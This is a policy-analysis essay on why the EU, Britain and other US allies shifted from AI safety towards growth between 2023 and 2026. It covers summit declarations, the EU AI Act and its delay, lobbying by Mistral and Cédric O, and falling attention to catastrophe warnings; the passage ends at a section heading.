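# Why US allies moved from AI safety to growth after 2024

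## What changed between Bletchley and Delhi, and how causes can be told apart

In 2023 most of the wealthy democracies allied to the United States treated advanced artificial intelligence mainly as a danger, something for governments to test and regulate. By 2025 most of them treated it mainly as a source of economic growth, and they delayed, dropped or softened planned rules. The "allied governments" discussed here are the European Union and its member states, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Their shift to growth, from preventing serious harm from AI towards adoption, investment and lighter rules, shows in both official statements and legal acts. Most observers agree that it happened but disagree about why, since several plausible causes were at work at the same time.

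### The starting point

Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, along with the EU. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they said that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because a model fails to act as people intend. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed that companies building frontier systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The declaration was not legally binding. On the second day, ten countries and the EU met leaders from ten companies to discuss testing. The companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind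 and Mistral, a French start-up then a few months old, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

To put this programme into practice, governments set up AI safety institutes, state bodies with the staff to examine advanced models. Britain's grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money (Kraus, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, 2025). The United States launched its own in November 2023, and Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for theirs. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a broader ministerial statement (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The leaders endorsed the institutes but now described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals of equal standing. On 21 November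 2024, sixteen days after Donald Trump's election, the institutes and offices of nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement (2024) commits members to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to reduce them.

The EU had meanwhile gone further and written binding law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha's (2025) introduction to the text, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as essentially product-safety legislation that places stricter duties on suppliers of riskier systems. The Act also bans some uses outright. Two sets of duties matter most for what followed.

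One set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added these rules, which were not in the Commission's first draft, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The other set covers high-risk systems, which are used where errors can badly harm people, for instance in hiring, credit or policing. The Commission supervises the general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most of the supervision of high-risk systems.

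| | Examples | Main duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The model behind ChatGPT | Technical documentation, respect for copyright, a summary of training content; for models with "systemic risk", also adversarial testing and incident reports | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems, stand-alone | Tools for hiring, detecting exam fraud, predicting offences | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
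| High-risk systems inside regulated products | Toys, medical devices | As for stand-alone systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties depend on technical standards and national authorities, which the general-purpose duties mostly do without. It is hard for an engineer to know what to build from a phrase like "human oversight", so European standards bodies were to write technical standards, and a company that followed them would be legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what the law requires, then defend its reading before an authority that its government may not yet have set up.

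### Changes of wording and changes of law

Word counts in summit texts give a rough measure of the shift. The body of the Bletchley declaration uses "safety" 12 times and "risk" or "risks" 18 times. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), a shorter text that leaders signed six months later, uses "safety" 8 times and "risk" or "risks" 4 times. The Statement on AI for Prosperity, which the leaders of the G7 (2025) issued at their summit in Alberta on 17 June 2025, does not contain "safety". It uses "safe" once, in the title of a 2024 plan, and "risks" once, in a passage on developing countries' fear of "disruption and exclusion". The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in Delhi in February 2026, does not contain "risk", "safety" or "safe".

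One sentence from each declaration shows the change more clearly than the totals do. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The Delhi declaration has nearly the same clause, but it refers to "potential security aspects" instead of risks and says that understanding them "remains important".

The Delhi text is weak evidence about allied governments in particular, because India hosted the summit and built it around development, and 90 countries endorsed the result, including Russia and Iran. The think tank CEPA argues that organisers deliberately secured this breadth by using voluntary platforms and guiding principles that create no firm expectations on testing, disclosure or liability. The need for consensus cannot fully explain the change, though, since China had also signed at Bletchley. The G7 is a cleaner comparison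 because its membership did not change. In 2023 its members agreed a voluntary code of conduct under the Hiroshima AI Process, which asked developers to test their models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. In 2025 the leaders wrote about small businesses, public services and power grids. A statement on prosperity will say little about bioweapons, but the leaders chose that theme themselves.

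Institutions changed their names too. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 the international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government reported in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute lists the same ten members as at the network's launch, and they still work on methods for evaluating advanced models.

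Separately, the EU and Britain withdrew or delayed AI legislation. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. In 2024, Britain's Labour government planned a law, the British AI bill, that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for testing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that the government had still not fulfilled this promise a year after its election. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending law, the AI omnibus, that delayed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months and those for regulated products by twelve.

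Changes in wording and changes in law probably result from different pressures. A government can rename an institute quickly and easily, and a summit host who wants the US to sign a communiqué has to draft it with Washington in mind. Postponing an EU law requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states, and the businesses that gain from the delay are mostly local.

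The two kinds of change also concerned different subjects. Bletchley was about frontier models. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, its nearest legal counterpart to Bletchley, began on schedule in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and enforcement followed a year later. That was two months after the G7 leaders had left safety out of their statement. The duties that the omnibus delayed cover hiring software and medical devices, which the Bletchley signatories mentioned only in passing. Explaining why leaders stopped talking about catastrophe therefore does not by itself explain the omnibus.

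### Seven explanations

Two of the proposed causes come from outside the allied countries. Trump's return to office in January 2025 gave governments that rely on American trade and protection a reason to drop rules his administration disliked. In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model strong enough to set off record losses in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. The release may have persuaded other governments that they could still compete in AI and would fall behind if they were cautious.

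One domestic explanation is that economic stagnation sent ministers in Brussels and London looking for productivity wherever they could find it, and made regulation look like a cost they could cut. A narrower explanation is that some governments did not want to burden a national champion, a domestic company that a government protects or promotes to compete in a global industry. Mistral is the standard example. A third explanation is lobbying. Companies large and small, American as well as European, pressed for lighter rules and may simply have succeeded.

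Another possible cause is a drop in salience, political scientists' term for how much attention politicians, the press or the public give an issue, as distinct from what they believe about it. Warnings of catastrophe could have lost salience after 2023 without any minister deciding that they were wrong.

The official explanation for the postponement appears in the omnibus itself, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), where European Union lawmakers point to late standards and to national authorities that did not yet exist. They argue that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs too much. On this view, lawmakers postponed the rules because the rules were not ready to apply, not because anyone had turned against safety.

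Kraus's essay of August 2025 is a useful early attempt to rank such causes. Kraus, a journalist who had worked for an American group campaigning on AI policy, puts Trump first. The Biden administration had led much of the earlier diplomacy, and a former White House adviser described the G7's code of conduct as "built heavily upon" promises that AI companies had made to Biden. Under Trump, Vice President JD Vance attacked regulation at the Paris summit of February 2025, the president signed an order preparing tariffs against foreign measures that harm American technology companies, and officials lobbied against implementing the AI Act. Kraus infers that foreign leaders who want calm relations with Washington may hesitate to push AI policies that diverge from its priorities. This inference is the least supported part of the argument. The evidence shows that the United States had a motive and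 the means to press its allies, but Kraus quotes no allied official who gave American pressure as the reason for a decision.

Kraus then looks for deeper reasons, because Trump "cannot singlehandedly explain" the change. The main example is France, which turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before the American election. Kraus links that turn to Mistral and its well-connected lobbyist Cédric O, a former digital minister. Kraus also gives broader reasons, starting with the substantial revenue AI companies had begun to earn. OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. According to Ipsos polling, optimism about AI products rose by 10 per cent in both France and Germany between 2022 and 2024. Governments also feared falling further behind, as the United States held roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and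 China held most of the rest. The essay predates the Commission's omnibus proposal and does not treat weak growth or late standards as separate causes.

Another possible cause is the speed of technical progress itself. Shamir and Khullar (2025), analysts at RAND Europe, wonder in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* whether it turned governments towards competition, since a more useful technology is more worth competing for. It may have, but the same progress makes the dangers more serious, so on its own it could as easily have led to stricter rules. It also reached every country at about the same time, so it does little to explain why some governments moved further than others.

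Part of the shift to growth may have been a return to earlier attitudes. Kraus traces G7 documents back to 2016 and finds enthusiasm for AI, then caution after ChatGPT, then enthusiasm again. Similarly, Ritchie and colleagues describe the British government promising a light-touch, "pro-innovation" approach in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If 2023 was the exception, this part of the shift needs no new cause beyond the fading of the original alarm.

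### Four tests of cause

No government has published a full account of its motives, and several of the seven explanations could be true at once. The public record can still rule some of them out, most simply by showing that a proposed cause came after the change it is meant to explain. France opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, about a year before Trump won the November 2024 election, so Trump did not cause the French turn. Governments do sometimes act in anticipation, and by the summer of 2024 a minister could have seen from American polls that Trump might win, but a change made a full year ahead is harder to explain that way. Passing this test is only weak evidence for an explanation, because many things happened before 2025.

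Another check is whether officials gave the same reason in private as in public. Officials choose public reasons to suit their audience. A government that has given way to a foreign power would rather talk about competitiveness, and one that wants credit in Washington may exaggerate how much it has conceded. The lawmakers' case for the omnibus is a public reason of this kind, drafted to survive scrutiny. It would be much more credible if minutes or letters never meant for publication showed the same worry about standards, and less credible if they focused on tariffs. President Emmanuel Macron gave a different public reason for simpler European rules in February 2025, telling the Paris audience that "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world", as quoted in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Private records are scarce, and the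 people who leak them usually favor one side.

A cause should also have a larger effect where it is stronger. If governments retreated from the AI Act to protect national champions, countries without one should have been slower to ask for relief. But Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the Act's rollout in the first half of 2025, although Sweden had no developer of general-purpose models comparable to Mistral. Some other motive was therefore enough in Sweden, though Mistral may still have influenced the French government. Comparisons like this are rough because there are only a handful of allied governments, they differ in many ways at once, and they copy each other.

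The remaining test is whether policy moves back when the supposed cause weakens. The official explanation of the omnibus can be tested this way because it includes dates. If the standards are finished before December 2027, the explanation will look sound if the high-risk duties then apply, and like a pretext if governments postpone them again. A reversal is good evidence for a supposed cause, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against it, because laws may be hard to change back, or companies and ministries may have since planned around the new position.

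That last possibility is a reason to distinguish between causes that start a change, causes that set its timing, and causes that keep it in place. Late standards could well have set the timing of the EU's delay, since the approach of August 2026 forced lawmakers either to move the date or to let the duties begin without the supporting standards. It is less clear that late standards started the change. The Act obliged member states to name their national authorities by August 2025, and the states that missed that deadline were among those that later voted for more time, so some of the unreadiness may have been a result of fading commitment as well as a reason for delay. Trump's return came too late to start France's turn in 2023, but it could still have made that turn harder to reverse.

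## 2023: France defends Mistral against rules for general-purpose models

In May 2022, France proposed that the AI Act cover general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed exempting them from the Act's binding rules. Between those dates, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Mistral was founded in France to compete with it.

France held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where member states negotiate laws, in the first half of 2022, so French officials drafted the compromises. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) explains that they deleted wording from the previous, Slovenian presidency under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. Under the replacement text, in the Council's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), makers of any general-purpose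 system that might be put to a high-risk use would have to meet several of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data quality, technical documentation and accuracy, and help companies building on their systems to comply. The stated aim was to divide responsibility fairly, since a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot easily document data it has never seen.

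Under the same text, a maker could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. The text also exempted micro, small and medium-sized firms altogether. Mistral had 22 employees in 2023 and would almost certainly have qualified, so the later reversal is smaller than it first looks. The country holding the presidency also drafts texts that it hopes other governments will accept, so this one is imperfect evidence of what France itself wanted.

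After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament's position of June 2023 added an article on "foundation models", the term negotiators then used for general-purpose models. Developers would have to show regulators the foreseeable risks of their models to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, according to *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

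Former Meta and Google researchers founded Mistral in April 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) reported that the French public investment bank, Bpifrance, took part and that the digital minister congratulated the company.

On 9 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy openly objected to any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group. Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that when he left the room he would have given the law at most a 10 per cent chance of passing.

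On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. They argued that the risk comes from how people apply AI, not from the technology, and asked for a code of conduct instead of legal duties. Developers would publish technical data sheets listing a model's intended uses and bias study results, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". Companies could choose whether to sign, but the commitments would bind those that did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

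### The argument for sheltering a domestic developer

The economic argument against the rules is that they impose fixed costs, which weigh most on the companies with the least revenue. Documenting a model takes roughly the same work whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has made this case repeatedly. In remarks reported by the Luxembourg magazine Paperjam, he said that large American platforms have the money, lawyers and lobbyists to absorb European rules, while start-ups' fixed costs climb much faster. He complained that EU laws on privacy, AI, data and copyright cover similar ground but each require different documents. By then Mistral had a compliance team of five, which would have been almost a quarter of its staff in 2023 but a negligible share of Google's.

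A higher cost for one start-up justifies changing a law only if the state has a reason to care whether that start-up survives. The usual reason given is dependence. If French companies and the French army can buy advanced models only from American suppliers, Washington has leverage over them. Cédric O, the former digital minister who joined Mistral, made this argument under oath to a parliamentary committee in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He said that without Mistral, France would have to work with the big American companies, and an American government could one day decide to cut France off. He added that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all grown rich in other businesses before they paid for their cloud infrastructure, so a country that wants its own infrastructure first needs a company successful enough to finance it.

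The governments concluded from these premises that the law should regulate the uses of models but not the models themselves. Mensch argued for this in November 2023, in a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) reproduced: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He compared models to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware, though governments ban only the malware. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the German developer Aleph Alpha also insisted that rules should apply to applications and not to models, in lobbying papers that the watchdog LobbyControl obtained, and the German government took up the point.

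Fixed costs justify relief for small developers, which France's own 2022 text had provided, but not for OpenAI and Google, which the joint paper would also have spared. Defenders could fairly answer that a small-firm exemption would expire just as a champion like Mistral, which meant to grow quickly, started to succeed. But that is an argument for a higher threshold, or for duties that rise with size. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), published in Fortune, reported a different objection from Axel Voss, the German conservative whom Zenner advised. Even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for users, he wrote, and Parliament was asking for exactly that.

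US technology companies made this argument before European start-ups took it up. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, OpenAI argued shortly before it released ChatGPT that regulation should address the risk of applications and not the technology, and minutes of a meeting in March 2023, before Mistral existed, show Microsoft telling the Commission the same. Mistral and Aleph Alpha gave the argument a European beneficiary, and ministers in Paris and Berlin could campaign for a French or German company far more easily than for Microsoft.

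### Cédric O and access to governments

Sources describe O as a co-founder of Mistral, an adviser to it or a lobbyist for it, and he was all three. He advised President Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. The committee's chairman read out this history at the 2026 hearing, where O also said under oath that he had co-founded the company.

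Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels over the summer of 2023, with O in charge of EU relations, according to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article by a Corporate Europe Observatory researcher. In June O had helped start an open letter against the Parliament's text, which 150 European businesses signed, including Airbus, Renault and Siemens. He warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much, Kraus reports. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, publicly objected that former ministers should not do political work on their old portfolio, and French senators also criticised O's position.

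Corporate Europe Observatory accuses O of reversing his position, because in 2022, while still a minister, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". O told the committee that his views had not changed. He said the provisions he opposed entered the text only in September 2023 and were the first to regulate the technology itself. That date cannot be right, because the open letter of June already attacked rules for foundation models. The rest of his defence is better supported. The French text of May 2022, from his last month in office, tied a developer's duties to possible high-risk uses and exempted small firms. O still says he would accept strict duties for risky applications or for companies with very many users. He objects to rules that depend on how much computing power was used to train a model. He also conceded that such rules are no problem for Mistral now that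 it has raised so much money, but said they burden smaller newcomers.

Some signs suggest that the start-ups' access to political leaders mattered, but none shows that it changed a minister's position. Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, dined with Macron at the Elysée Palace. Dust's founder later wrote a post about telling the state's leaders something one week and hearing them announce it the next, but the post does not mention the AI Act. Mensch and O also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside Meta and Google. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder also attended a retreat of the whole cabinet in August.

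### Counting the lobbying

The political scientist Bonnamy made the widest count of lobbying on the Act in a 2025 working paper, summarised in *The European Union's Approach to Strategic Technology Governance* (Vanhoonacker, Christiansen and Lucenti, 2026). Using the published diaries of members of the Parliament and of commissioners' private offices, she identified 427 organisations that lobbied on the Act in 1,111 meetings between 2020 and 2024. In her network analysis, the big American technology companies dominated among lobbyists from outside the EU, and Chinese ones were marginal.

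Corporate Europe Observatory has published two figures for the share of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 that were with business. The first, published in November 2023, was 86 per cent and covered only part of the year. It was based on a published count of 97 meetings: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The second, published in March 2024, was 78 per cent for the whole year, with no count and no explanation of the difference. Meetings recorded after the first count could explain it. The share would fall to 78 per cent with eleven more meetings if none were with business, or with about thirty more if half were.

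Businesses took part in 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament had registered by 12 October 2023. That was 67 per cent, up from 56 per cent in 2019 to 2022. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when two leading members proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The Parliament later dropped the idea in favour of lighter duties.

These numbers are weak evidence about what happened in November. Companies facing a new law naturally ask for more meetings than anyone else, and a count does not show which meetings changed anyone's mind. More importantly, the diaries cover Brussels, while the reversal took place in Paris, Berlin and Rome, so neither dataset includes Mistral's dinner with Macron or Aleph Alpha's dozen meetings with German ministers.

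The Biden administration also lobbied European policymakers. In August 2023 it sent them a list of suggested edits, including one that would have let the experts who check foundation models be "sufficiently" rather than fully independent. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) had described an earlier American lobbying effort. The US government therefore objected to parts of the AI Act before Trump returned to office, though Biden's officials proposed amendments and did not threaten tariffs.

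### What the final law kept

Negotiators settled the Act in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. Shortly before, the Commission had offered a compromise that avoided the phrase "foundation models" but still required the makers of powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring.

| Text | Models covered | Main duties | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| French presidency draft, May 2022 | General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses; small and medium firms exempt | Risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy | Binding |
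| Parliament's position, June 2023 | All foundation models | Demonstrate foreseeable risks; for generative models, also label output and summarise copyrighted training data | Binding |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Models whose developers sign a code | Data sheets, bias results, intended uses | Sanctions only after repeated breaches |
| Final Act, agreed December 2023 | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above a threshold of training compute | Documentation, copyright, training summary; testing and incident reports above the threshold | Binding |

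The three governments lost on their central demand, since the rules stayed in the law and were compulsory, but they won substantial concessions on what the rules required. The law left out most of what the Parliament had wanted for every model, including checks on fundamental rights, and kept heavier duties only for models above the compute threshold. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 had crossed that threshold as of March 2024. Vanhoonacker and colleagues also conclude that the lobbying freed general-purpose AI from many safeguards but could not prevent a binding framework, although they rely on Corporate Europe Observatory for the point about safeguards.

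The American companies did not all get what they wanted either. In October 2023 Microsoft had asked member states to regulate only the most capable models, and the agreed rules partly did so. Google had asked negotiators to reject a special tier for advanced models, but they adopted one.

The threat to Mistral's existence was probably exaggerated. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said the text had improved significantly at the end of the negotiations. Mensch has since called the rules workable and said that they are not Europe's biggest problem, according to MLex's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*. These statements don't refute O's warning, which concerned a heavier text. But in July 2023, a month after the Parliament adopted that text, Mistral said it intended to comply fully with the coming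 Act, and The Irish Times suggested that regulation might even give the company an advantage over American rivals.

In February 2024, weeks before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested €15 million and would train and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Critics asked whether Mistral, Europe's champion, had been lobbying for an American company all along. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies were negotiating while the Act was under discussion. He reported that many people involved had seen lobbying by the big American tech companies fade towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front. The Commission said it would look at the deal under competition law.

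O, who no longer speaks for Mistral, answered in general terms in his 2026 testimony. He said that taking foreign money does not necessarily mean giving up sovereignty, since Mark Zuckerberg owns about a fifth of Facebook's parent company and clearly controls it. European start-ups, he said, go to American investors because Europeans will not supply billions. He has a point on the narrow charge, since Microsoft's €15 million was a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first round. Mistral and Microsoft also both made models, which is enough to explain why they wanted the same thing without a secret arrangement. The deal does more to weaken the argument from independence, because a developer that trains on Microsoft's servers gives France less protection from an American government that might cut off access to American technology.

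### How far the explanation travels

The national-champion explanation fits France well. The government proposed rules before Mistral existed and opposed them after it appeared. French officials said openly that the rules would hurt French companies, so there is little need to guess at a hidden motive. Trump's election, DeepSeek's R1 and the French investment pledges of February 2025 all came later, so they don't explain the change. But the proposal had changed too. The text France opposed was broader than its own draft and lacked comparable protection for small firms, so France might have objected to the Parliament's version even without Mistral. Macron had also courted technology start-ups since 2017, and Mistral gave that policy a specific company to protect and made it more urgent.

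This explanation accounts for less of what came later. Mistral objected to the rules for general-purpose models, and the omnibus did not change the dates for those rules. O told the committee that he regretted the delay to the high-risk duties, especially where children use AI, even though those duties would cost his new education company money. Companies' 2025 demand for a pause needs a separate explanation.

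Germany fits this explanation moderately well. Its government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch, as Meyer noted. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. An internal memo from April 2023 suggests that his ministry also wanted publicity. It recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because the media were covering the subject so much. Aleph Alpha also faded. Berthelot and Bergen (2025) of Bloomberg reported that by January 2025 well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered, and Mistral was the only European company left that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google. If Berlin had mainly wanted to protect Aleph Alpha, its interest in lighter rules should have weakened from then on.

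Italy had no developer of similar standing. It may have hoped to gain from a European AI industry wherever it was based, and its ministers had discussed industrial cooperation on AI with their French and German counterparts in October 2023. It may also have wanted French and German goodwill on other matters. Its motive is not clear from the public evidence.

Protecting a national AI company does not explain why Britain delayed its AI bill, because Britain had no equivalent of Mistral. Stability AI sold through an exclusive partnership with Amazon, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. In November 2023, while France was defending Mistral, Britain was hosting the Bletchley summit. Labour's planned bill would have fallen almost entirely on American-owned companies, so if governments were mainly protecting their own companies, Britain should have found its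 bill easier to pass than France would have. Ministers delayed it anyway. They may have wanted those American companies to invest in Britain, or feared how Washington would react.

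## 2023 to early 2025: how far attention to catastrophe warnings fell

Britain delayed its AI bill even though it had no equivalent of France's Mistral to protect. One possible reason is that politicians stopped thinking about catastrophe. The subject was hard to avoid in the spring of 2023, but by February 2025 the organisers of an international AI summit could leave it off the main programme. Politicians, journalists and the public do not always pay attention to the same things at the same time, so it is less clear that everyone lost interest, or that fading interest changed policy.

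### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and about 1,800 researchers signed it, according to the journalist Harkness (2023), but no major developer paused.

The second warning was a one-sentence statement published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. As an MP later read it into Hansard, the British parliamentary record, it begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The statement did not call for any specific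 action, which probably made it easier for company executives to sign.

British editors gave the warning great prominence. *AI blessing or threat*, by the broadcaster Humphrys, quoted that week's front pages, including the Daily Mail's "AI could wipe out humanity", and noted that the BBC had led its news programmes with the story. In early June newspapers reported that an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. On 29 June MPs held a debate on AI, which Matt Warman, the Conservative who moved it, described as their first general debate on the subject (House of Commons, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

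Some of the people behind the warnings also had access to governments. Hassabis's company took part in the Bletchley summit. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites the speech as a sign of the warning's political reach. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, is one of the best-known people to warn of catastrophe. In October 2024 the Commission appointed him to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose models. At least one prominent advocate therefore still had access more than a year after the warnings made the front pages, when that coverage had ended.

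Access and attention did not produce a British law. In late 2023 a parliamentary committee asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether to expect an AI bill that session. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she answered "No," then said that Britain was investing more in AI safety than any other nation. Labour planned its bill the following year. If attention to catastrophe had been the main driver of British legislation, the government should have promised a bill in 2023.

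### What the counts measure

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) publishes the most regular count of politicians' attention to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) found that mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the legislatures of 80 countries rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. Britain had the most, with 405. The *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counted each legislative session only once, however often members used the term. By that method, the total for 75 countries and territories rose again, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024.

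Spain, Ireland and Australia were the top three in 2024, and Britain was no longer among them. The change of method, rather than a collapse of interest, could explain this, because Britain's total since 2016 fell from 1,490 in the first edition to 710 in the second, even though the second covers an extra year.

General discussion of AI kept rising for longer. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments and found that attention to AI grew between 2023 and 2026. But measures like this count a speech about hospital software the same as a speech about extinction, so they cannot show whether catastrophe took up a smaller part of the discussion.

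*Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, a University of Helsinki study by Ajda Pretnar Žagar, used software to group sentences mentioning AI in British parliamentary debates by subject. Speeches from 2015 to July 2022 fell into four groups: healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry. When she added debates from December 2022 to April 2024, a new group about risks appeared, at around the time of the Bletchley summit. The most distinctive words of 2023 were mainly about the summit. In 2024 members referred less to particular events and more to legislation, developers' responsibilities and the labelling of AI-generated content.

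This might reflect fading alarm, but it might also reflect politicians moving from worrying about a problem to writing rules for it. The earlier set of speeches includes any that mention AI, while the later set includes only those from debates with AI in the title, where members are more likely to discuss risk at length. This difference in selection could explain some of the apparent rise in 2023.

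*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared press articles from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using software that identifies the kind of situation a sentence describes. It found that coverage became more cautious and even alarmist after the release. The number of articles about AI also rose massively, so readers would have seen far more warnings than before. But a cautious article may be about fraud or lost jobs rather than extinction. A University of Nottingham blogger who searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for AI and "existential risk" found just over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, with a noticeable rise from about 2017.

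Even at the peak, coverage was mixed. Roe and Perkins, in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, studied 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found a "complex and at times paradoxical" picture, with promise alongside danger. In Sweden, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), opinion writers emphasised short-term risks more after ChatGPT appeared but said little about long-term ones. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites research finding that news about AI is generally positive and led by industry. The institute's own 2018 study of British media found that nearly 60 per cent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. The extinction headlines of May 2023 look like a brief interruption to that pattern.

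None of these press studies tracks extinction coverage through 2025. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year by a fierce critic of the warnings, says that "AI panic" peaked and then fell during 2024. This is plausible, since few stories stay on front pages for a year, but the review gives no count, so the size of the fall is a guess.

There is even less evidence that the public stopped worrying. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) refers to "declining public interest" by the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024 but cites no poll. Kraus reports Ipsos figures showing a ten-point rise in optimism in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024, but these concern whether AI products do more good than harm. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still fear what a much stronger model might do. The comparison also begins before or around ChatGPT's release, so opinion could have improved early and then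 stayed level, or even worsened, after the warnings of mid-2023. For the United States, Kraus gives a rise of four points and adds that other American polls still show high levels of some concerns. These figures do not cover Canada or Britain, where the extinction story was front-page news.

### Four reasons attention might have fallen

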